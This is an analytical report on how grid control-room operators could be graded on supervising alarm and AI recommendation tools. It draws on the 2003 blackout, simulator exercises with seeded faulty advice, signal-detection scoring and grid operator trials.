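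The objection is therefore a good reason to reword indicators and combine several kinds of evidence, but not to give up on the competency, because task checks that measure only the outcome have the opposite fault.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout shows how much such a competency might have achieved. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled. The rest of the energy management system generally kept collecting valid measurements, so the operators could have monitored the grid by manually scanning their displays, but they did not know they needed to. The Task Force found that they received several clues over the next hour and a half.

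| Time | Clue | Response in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:25 | A caller discusses the failure of three remote computer consoles | Nobody suspects the alarms |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, asks about a line that tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators have seen no alarm; they discuss the call at 14:51 but do not pursue it |
| 14:54 | Charts driven by the failed computers go flat | No sign that anyone notices |
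| 15:19 | AEP confirms the trip from equipment at its substation | The operator sees no problem because there was no alarm |
| 15:35 | A nuclear plant and other callers report disturbances | Operators begin to worry but think the fault lies elsewhere |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that nothing seems to be updating | First clear sign that anyone in the control room recognises the failure |

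By 15:42, the alarms had been dead for 88 minutes and three major lines had failed. The operators' central mistake was to use the silence of the alarms as evidence against AEP's report, when the report was also evidence against the alarms. Assume that working alarms would always have registered the trip. Then either the alarms were down or the caller was wrong, and the chance that the alarms were down was

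d / [d + (1 − d) × f]

where d is the chance that the alarms had failed before anyone called, and f is the chance that the caller was wrong. If d was 1% and f was 5%, the first call raised the chance of an alarm failure to about 17%. If the confirmation at 15:19 cut f to 0.5%, the chance rose to about 67%. The numbers are invented, but FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, so the operators had reason to take the possibility seriously. The evidence may have looked weaker at the time. A minute after its second call, AEP itself decided to treat its equipment's record of the trip as a fluke.

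The disagreement indicator fits this failure best. An operator who had learned to treat a conflicting report as a possible sign of a tool fault might have investigated at 14:32, 33 minutes before the first of the three lines failed for good. The switches on the line in AEP's first call would have looked normal, because the line had reconnected within seconds. The alarm log would have been more revealing, because its latest entry was 18 minutes old.

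The reasoned decision fits less well, because alarms give warnings, not recommendations. But the operators dismissed AEP's report because they had seen no alarm, a reason that depended entirely on the alarm system. A company that gave credit for any stated reason would have given credit for this mistake.

The input indicator applies better at the Midwest ISO (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator. At about 14:40, staff there discovered that the state estimator was not running automatically. The estimator then failed to find a solution because its model showed a tripped Ohio line as still in service. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem. An operator wrongly replied that it was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution on that basis. The operator then phoned PJM, the line's reliability coordinator, and learned that the line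 had tripped. Calling PJM earlier would have been a simple way to check an important input.

Grading operators could not have prevented many of the other failures. FirstEnergy's computers automatically paged IT staff when the main server failed at 14:41 and again when its backup failed at 14:54. The IT staff restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not tell the operators about the failure or ask them whether the alarms were working. The fault-reporting indicator describes the skill that was missing, but the people who needed it were IT staff, not system operators. FERC's 2010 proposal notes that FERC had earlier ordered NERC to consider mandatory training for staff who support energy management systems.

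FirstEnergy also had no alarm to warn that the alarm system had stopped. It had no map board showing the state of its main lines, and it did not routinely run contingency analysis. Even highly skilled operators would have struggled to keep track of the system's state. The five main deficiencies that the Task Force lists under poor situational awareness at FirstEnergy all concern the company's procedures, communications or tools, though it separately found that the operators lacked adequate training for emergencies. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions by individuals, groups and organisations, but a competency for operators would address only the decisions of individuals.

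Better supervision might still have prevented the blackout. The three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, which operators could not trim from the control room. But according to the investigators' model, disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the line whose loss at 16:06 set off the wider collapse. By 15:46, the operators would have had to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand, and even that might have been too late. An operator who identified the alarm failure at 15:19 could have found the lost line, understood the danger and persuaded colleagues to cut off customers in the 22 minutes before 15:41, but success would have been far from certain.

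The close match between the indicators and the blackout is also weak evidence that the indicators are the right ones, because two of the seven draw on the Task Force's own findings and advice and so were bound to fit. A fairer test would apply the list to failures that were not used to write it.

### Three ways to use the indicators

A company could grade the supervision of tools as a separate competency, which would make it easier to spot an operator who accepts everything the tools suggest. One objection is that this competency would overlap with others, since most of the pilot behaviours behind the draft belong to situation awareness, decision-making and workload management. For pilots, this overlap lets instructors record the same lapse under several competencies. A grid company that graded nothing else would not have that problem, and it could adopt this one competency without first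 writing a whole framework. The problem would arise if it later added grades for situation awareness or decision-making.

The second possibility is to spread the indicators over those broader competencies, much as ICAO does for air traffic controllers. The indicators for inputs, disagreement and the system picture would go under situation awareness, and those for the independent check and the reasoned decision under decision-making. This makes sense because judging a tool's advice is much like judging a colleague's. The arrangement would also last longer if software eventually supports every task. But a grade for situation awareness would combine the supervision of tools with everything else an operator has to notice, so an operator who is excellent with raw measurements but careless with a tool's recommendations could get an average grade. There are also no agreed definitions of these competencies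 for grid operators to which the indicators could be added. PNNL's ratings of awareness and critical thinking are a possible start.

Adding tool conditions to existing tasks would be the easiest change under PER-005-2, which already requires companies to verify each operator on each assigned task. The task "relieve an overloaded line" could include the condition "while the recommendation tool is using an outdated network model". Assessors would need no new competency, and the company would learn whether operators can handle a bad tool in the situations that matter most. However, a company with 40 tasks would need 120 checks for each operator if it tested every task with the tool right, wrong and unavailable, and it would have no grade that combined the results.

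The best starting point is to add tool conditions to a few tasks where wrong advice would do the most harm, and to have assessors record the same seven indicators for each. This adds little work, and the records would help to test whether supervising tools is a single ability. If operators who question a bad alarm summary also tend to question a bad overload recommendation, a separate competency would be worth grading. If the two are unrelated, a single grade would mislead, and the company should keep assessing the tasks separately. A trial with about 30 operators would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two such tasks, so a large control room could run it alone and smaller utilities could combine their results.

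## How the competency could be graded in a grid simulator

A utility can identify operators who accept every recommendation by adding faulty advice to a few of its riskiest simulator tasks. Correct advice is just as necessary for grading. If every recommendation were wrong, an operator who rejected them all would score 100%, but on shift would reject good advice from a tool that is nearly always right.

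### A three-hour exercise

In this illustrative exercise, an operator works through three hours of a simulated summer storm with normal staffing and receives 20 recommendations from the company's usual tools. Fifteen are correct, and the designers planted errors in the other five. The operator has an average of nine minutes per recommendation, so most have to be small decisions.

| Seeded error | Evidence the operator could find | Time to respond |
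|---|---|---|
| Alarm summary blames a failed sensor, but a line has tripped | Neighbouring lines have picked up the lost flow | 5 minutes |
| Advice to raise output at a plant already at its maximum | The plant's output display | 5 minutes |
| Overload advice treats an open line as in service | The substation's staff can confirm the line's status | 15 minutes |
| Moving generation cures one overload but creates another | A study of the proposed change | 15 minutes |
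| Reserve advice uses a wind forecast from before the storm sped up | A newer forecast and falling wind output | 60 minutes |

The tool's errors should be realistic and not gross, like the deliberate mistakes IATA recommends that flight instructors make. Some of the tool's correct advice should also look odd, so that an operator can't do well by rejecting anything unfamiliar. For example, the tool might correctly recommend opening one line to relieve another, which operators seldom do.

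The deadlines vary because an operator who questions advice well under one deadline may not do so under another. Koster and colleagues had operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT think aloud, and found that their decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. An operator planning for tomorrow has hours to think but a poor forecast, while one facing an overload now has good information but hardly any time.

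Designers also have to decide which advice counts as wrong. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) call establishing the right answer a major challenge, because operators can solve the same problem in several ways. They used two scores instead. The *system penalty* adds up how far equipment is outside its limits, and the *action penalty* measures how much the operator changed to reach that state. A designer could count advice as wrong only if following it leaves equipment outside its limits when another available plan would not. Advice that works but cuts off customers unnecessarily is a matter of degree, so it is better left out of the five.

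An error rate of 25% is unrealistically high, but if a tool is wrong 2% of the time, an operator would have to see about 250 recommendations to encounter five errors, which is too many for a practical session. The storm makes the higher rate more plausible, and designers can vary the number of errors between sessions so that operators don't stop checking after the fifth. Even so, operators will be more suspicious of the tool in the exercise than on an ordinary night.

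### Why accuracy is a poor score

Suppose three operators take the exercise. Operator A accepts every recommendation, B rejects four of the five wrong ones but also three correct ones, and C rejects one wrong recommendation and accepts the rest.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
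| Overall accuracy | 75% | 80% | 80% |

A is only five percentage points behind B without exercising any judgement, and C matches B despite acting on four wrong recommendations. Accuracy also depends on how many errors the designers include. With one error in 20 recommendations, A would be right 95% of the time, while an operator with B's rates would still average 80%.

Two separate rates show the difference. The *hit rate* (H) is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the *false alarm rate* (F) is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. For A, both are 100%. For B, they are 80% and 20%. These terms come from signal detection theory, which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply to people taking advice from AI. The theory combines the rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

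d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve. For B, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is about 1.68. d′ is zero for an operator who accepts good and bad advice equally often. A second measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], describes the operator's tendency to accept or reject advice. It is zero for B, negative for operators who lean towards accepting and positive for those who lean towards rejecting.

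The distinction matters because how readily an operator should accept advice depends on the tool. Berger and colleagues show that when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, leaning towards accepting its advice improves the results. An operator who has learned to accept most advice from a tool that is right 98% of the time may do worse in an exercise where 25% of the advice is wrong, without being any worse at telling good advice from bad. An assessor should therefore be slower to criticise operators for tending to accept advice than for failing to tell good advice from bad.

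The formula fails for Operator A because z has no finite value at 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A's hit rate becomes 15.5/16 and the false alarm rate 5.5/6. But this gives A a d′ of 0.48, although A did not discriminate, because the numbers of correct and wrong recommendations are unequal and the correction shifts one rate more than the other. C would get 1.19, close to B's corrected 1.45. With so few errors, a company should report the two rates to the operator and keep d′ for analysing larger groups.

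Neither rate distinguishes relying on the tool from agreeing with it. If B would have moved the same generation anyway, accepting the advice is not evidence of trust. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by comparing people's decisions before and after they see the advice. *Over-reliance* then means abandoning a correct decision for wrong advice, and the opposite failure is keeping a wrong decision when the advice is correct. In perhaps four of the 20 cases, assessors could ask for the operator's own plan before showing the recommendation. Doing so every time would make the exercise less like a real shift, where the advice often comes first.

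Telling good advice from bad seems to be hard for most people. Berger and colleagues analysed more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.43. People who were better at the task itself were not systematically better at using advice, and explanations from the AI did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. None of the datasets concerned the grid, but a company should not assume that its most experienced operators will be good at judging AI advice.

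### How little one session can settle

Operator B caught four of five errors, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 99%, so B might catch nearly all errors or miss most of them. The estimate for correct advice is more precise because there were 15 cases, but its interval still runs from about 52% to 96%. The approximate interval for d′ is 0.2 to 3.1.

More sessions would narrow the interval slowly. If B took six different exercises over three years and caught 24 of 30 errors, it would run from 61% to 92%, assuming that B's ability stayed the same and the errors were about equally hard. The errors would have to be new each time, and colleagues would have to keep them secret. Wenskovitch and colleagues alternated scenarios with and without AI advice and never repeated a scenario on the same day, but their participant solved one from memory.

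The scores are more useful for assessing a whole control room than a single operator. If 30 operators each face the same five errors, the company has 150 decisions to analyse. If 24 of the 30 miss the outdated wind forecast, the most likely explanation is a poor display or a gap in the training, so giving those 24 people low grades would be the wrong response.

### PNNL's measures

The scores for accepting and rejecting advice do not show how an operator reached a decision. Three measures that Fallon presented for PNNL in April 2026 could help show this. The first is the trainer's rating of situation awareness from 1 to 5. Suppose an operator knows that a line has tripped (5) and understands that a neighbouring line is close to its limit (4), but does not foresee that evening demand will overload it (2). The average of 3.7 would hide the low rating, so the trainer should keep the three ratings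 separate.

The other two measures concern the displays an operator opens after an event. Say the ideal sequence is the alarm summary, the network diagram, the generation control display and the contingency results. The operator opens the network diagram, the alarm summary, the contingency results and a voltage display. Three displays match, one is extra and one is missing, so

content accuracy = 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60

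Order accuracy looks only at the displays that both sequences share. K is their number, here three. L is the length of the longest series that appears in the same order in both, even with other displays in between. The operator swapped the first two, so the longest such series has two displays, for example the alarm summary followed by the contingency results:

order accuracy = L / K = 2 / 3 ≈ 0.67

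An operator who opened only the alarm summary would get 1/1 for order, so the order score means little unless it is reported with content accuracy.

An unusual order may also be good practice. If a neighbouring company has just phoned to report which line tripped, the operator has good reason to go straight to the network diagram. Experienced people skip steps, too. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) mapped 20 steps that TenneT's operators were expected to follow with an AI tool. The only departure they saw was that operators sometimes skipped the last two steps because they already knew which switches to operate. Fallon's formula would give those operators 18/20, or 0.90, so they would lose marks because of their experience.

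Both formulas also treat all displays as equally important and ignore what the operator understood. PNNL has presented the logging as a plan, without results. For now, an odd sequence is better used to prompt a question in the debriefing than to lower a grade.

### Trials with grid operators

Few researchers have watched people with control-room expertise use machine advice, and none appears to have published a test of whether working grid operators can tell good advice from bad.

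PNNL's 2022 pilot came close to this kind of grading. Wenskovitch and colleagues built seven scenarios on a standard test network and asked one participant to handle threatened overloads and voltage problems, with and without a recommendation tool called ACAT. The participant wore a heart monitor and filled in questionnaires about trust and workload, while the simulator logged each action. He took longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios, though the difference was not statistically significant. In five of the seven, he trusted the tool less than his written procedures on every measure.

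He had reasons to distrust ACAT, which often recommended cutting off customers. Operators treat this as a last resort, and he solved every scenario without it. ACAT also identified parts of the network by number, while operators know substations by name. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. In one scenario, his solution with the tool required much less intervention than his solutions without it, but he had already worked through the problem once. Because the pilot study had only one participant and used an early prototype, it is better evidence about methods than about operators.

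In one of its scenarios with the tool, the participant found a complete solution in the study program, then decided he could leave out one switching action when he applied it to the simulated grid. He was confident, but some equipment stayed outside its limits. An assessor who had looked only at his study would have given him full credit, so the log has to record what operators do as well as what they check.

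In the trial by Viebahn and colleagues, all eight senior operators who use TenneT's GridOptions tool worked through 11 small tasks each in the control room. Average task success was 90 out of 100, nobody failed a task, and four of the eight needed no help. Trust averaged 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated workload and usability, and found the tool very easy to use.

These results are good for the tool's design, but they measure only whether operators can use the tool. The tests included no cases in which the AI offered a poorer solution, and Viebahn and colleagues suggest adding some. They also expect a heavier workload could change the results.

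GridOptions also complicates the scoring because it shows several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This design is partly meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance. An assessor could still seed an error by giving one attractive option a hidden flaw, then record whether the operator chose a safe one. But if three of four options are safe, an operator who picks at random will be right 75% of the time, so the assessor needs to compare the score with 75%, not zero.

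A larger experiment is feasible. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports on 92 people who worked in a simulated control room modelled on a formaldehyde plant, in four groups of 23 with different levels of support, including one with AI. Most were young and trained in chemical engineering, so the results would be weak evidence about veteran grid operators, but a grid study could use the same design. Some of the tools already exist. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, the EU project AI4REALNET has drawn up an evaluation framework with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, along with software agents that simulate failures and cyber-attacks.

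### A word picture for operators

Flight instructors use word pictures with terms such as "many" and "most", which two assessors can interpret differently. In a grid version, designers could avoid this by listing in advance every moment in the exercise that calls for one of the seven draft indicators. Each moment counts as an opportunity, and the assessor records whether the operator took it. The percentages below are a starting point that a company would adjust after a trial.

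| Grade | How well the operator supervised the tools | Opportunities taken | Response to good and bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | In an exemplary manner | 90% or more | Always fits the amount of checking to the stakes |
| 4 | Effectively | 75–89% | Questions nearly all doubtful advice and seldom delays sound advice |
| 3 | Adequately | 60–74% | Questions most doubtful advice, with some needless rejections |
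| 2 | At the minimum acceptable level | 40–59% | Questions advice only when the fault is obvious |
| 1 | Ineffectively | Under 40% | Accepts or rejects with little regard for the evidence |

If the last two columns give different grades, the assessor uses the lower one. The outcome on the simulated grid does not affect the grade, so an operator cannot get a good grade just because the tool happened to be right. The assessor records the outcome separately as a possible reason for training.

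For Operator B, the assessor combines the log with notes and a debriefing. Wenskovitch and colleagues did not ask their participant to think aloud, because it could have affected his concentration and the workload measurements, and interviewed him after each scenario instead. An assessor could do the same and replay the log to help the operator remember. Four of the 20 cases might look like this:

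| Advice | What the log shows | Operator's reason | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload advice that treats an open line as in service (wrong) | Checked the line, phoned the substation, rejected the advice after four minutes | The line showed no flow | Inputs and independent check shown |
| Move generation, creating a second overload (wrong) | Accepted in 40 seconds without a study; reversed the change three minutes later | Assumed the tool had run a study | Independent check missed; disagreement noticed |
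| Open one line to relieve another (correct) | Rejected in 15 seconds without a study | "We never do that" | Reasoned decision missed |
| Add reserves for the evening (correct) | Compared two forecasts and declined | The newer forecast showed more wind | Reasoned decision shown |

In the last case B turned down correct advice for a good reason. It counts against the hit rate but not against the grade.

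Suppose the designers listed 32 opportunities and Operator B took 23 of them, or 72%. B ran six of the eight independent checks that the situation called for, but reported only two of four tool faults. B's performance fits a 3 in both columns. The assessor also notes that an overload lasted three minutes and recommends practice with urgent advice. Operator A's accuracy differed from B's by only five points, but A took three of the 32 opportunities and gets a 1. A twice gave a sound reason for accepting advice and once described the state of the grid correctly.

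The grade is still rough. If B had taken one more opportunity, B would have reached 75%, enough for a 4 if the assessor also judged B's handling of advice good enough. Designers also choose which behaviours the opportunities test, so an exercise with many chances to report faults would have given B a lower score. A company should call the result provisional until it has several results.

### Who grades, and what a grade is for

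An operator's supervisor knows the grid and the job, and NERC already accepts supervisors' check sheets as evidence that someone can perform a task. But supervisors influence operators' shifts and promotions, and they may have chosen the tool. Trainers are more independent, though they may know less about how the software fails. Fallon's project sensibly has both a grid trainer and human factors researchers on its team. A utility could have its trainer grade the session and ask someone from another company to grade the log and a recording without seeing the trainer's grade. The tool's supplier could help design realistic errors but should have no part in grading, because it has an interest in blaming the operator rather than the tool.

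Before grading operators, assessors should all grade recordings of the same three performances: one operator who accepts everything, one who rejects everything and one like B. An assessor who ranks the first above the third is probably rewarding speed and confidence. Logs record whether the operator ran a study, so assessors can spend their time on whether a reason was good enough, where they are most likely to disagree.

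Whether the grade should decide if someone may work is more contentious. The argument for it is that an operator who follows bad advice can endanger the grid, and a company that knows this has to act on it. One argument against it is that a short test often gives the wrong result. Suppose a company requires operators to catch at least four of five errors. An operator who catches 80% of errors in the long run would fail about 26% of the time, and one who catches only half would pass about 19% of the time. If the company acted only after two failures in a row, it would wrongly act against the good operator about 7% of the time and correctly act on the weak one about 66% of the time. That is accurate enough to justify extra training, but not to end someone's career.

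Operators would also behave differently if their jobs depended on the result, because the safest approach for them would be to check everything, which is poor supervision on a busy shift. Their results could also stay on record. Under PER-005-2, a company must keep its evidence of compliance for three years or back to its last audit, whichever is longer. If the company used the exercise to verify that operators can perform a task, auditors could inspect the results.

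A company could start by using the grades only for training, separate from the required task checks. A grade of 1 should still have a consequence, but this can be a limit on the operator's use of the tool. Until the operator has had more training and taken a new exercise, a colleague could confirm any advice from the tool that involves switching or large changes in generation, or the company could turn off the recommendations at that desk. The operator would keep working with methods the company has already verified they can use. These limits become impractical once a control room can no longer run without the tool, and by then the company would need much stronger evidence than one exercise provides.

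### The cost for small companies

Designing the exercise is most of the work, and it takes nearly as long for eight operators as for 60. Suppose the design takes 120 hours, and each session takes eight hours of the operator's and assessor's time, including the debriefing. A company with 60 operators would need 10 hours per operator, and one with eight would need 23. Designing new errors for the next session would widen the gap again. Small companies may also lack a simulator, since PER-005-2 requires simulation training only from companies responsible for the most critical grid limits.

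Several utilities could share an exercise on a standard network like the one in PNNL's pilot. PNNL offers credit hours towards NERC certification to attract utilities to its training, and a shared exercise could offer them too. But operators would not know the network. Wenskovitch and colleagues had to train their participant on the pilot's network, and much of an operator's ability to spot bad advice comes from knowing roughly how each plant affects each line on their own network.

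A cheaper alternative is a tabletop exercise, in which a trainer shows the operator 20 recommendations on saved screens from the company's own system and asks what to do. It needs no simulator and can use real errors from the tool's records. It would test whether operators can recognise bad advice, but not whether they would check for it when distracted by other work. For a company with eight operators, that may be a reasonable compromise, particularly if the trainer adds interruptions and a time limit.

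### Time and blame

Grading could also do harm. NERC has warned that demanding more scrutiny from operators without giving them more time shifts the blame onto them. If a tool makes 25 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and a proper study of each takes four minutes, checking them all would take 100 minutes. If the company orders operators to check everything but leaves staffing and other duties unchanged, they will skip some checks, and after an accident the company can blame them for breaking the rule.

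An exercise can have the same flaw. If the operator has two minutes to answer and the study takes four, the operator misses the error because of how the job is designed. Designers should therefore try the exercise on experienced operators, with the usual number of phone calls and alarms, and remove any error those operators cannot catch in the time allowed. During the session, the assessor should count a check as missed only if the operator had time for it. In the pilot with ACAT, an operator who lost time translating numbers into substation names could easily have got a low grade for a fault in the display.

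Sometimes the company would do better to change how people use the tool. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. But it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and an operator working alone at night doesn't have one. It was also about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong, and on the grid those may be the cases that matter most. A company could test both arrangements with the same seeded errors before deciding whether to add training or staff.
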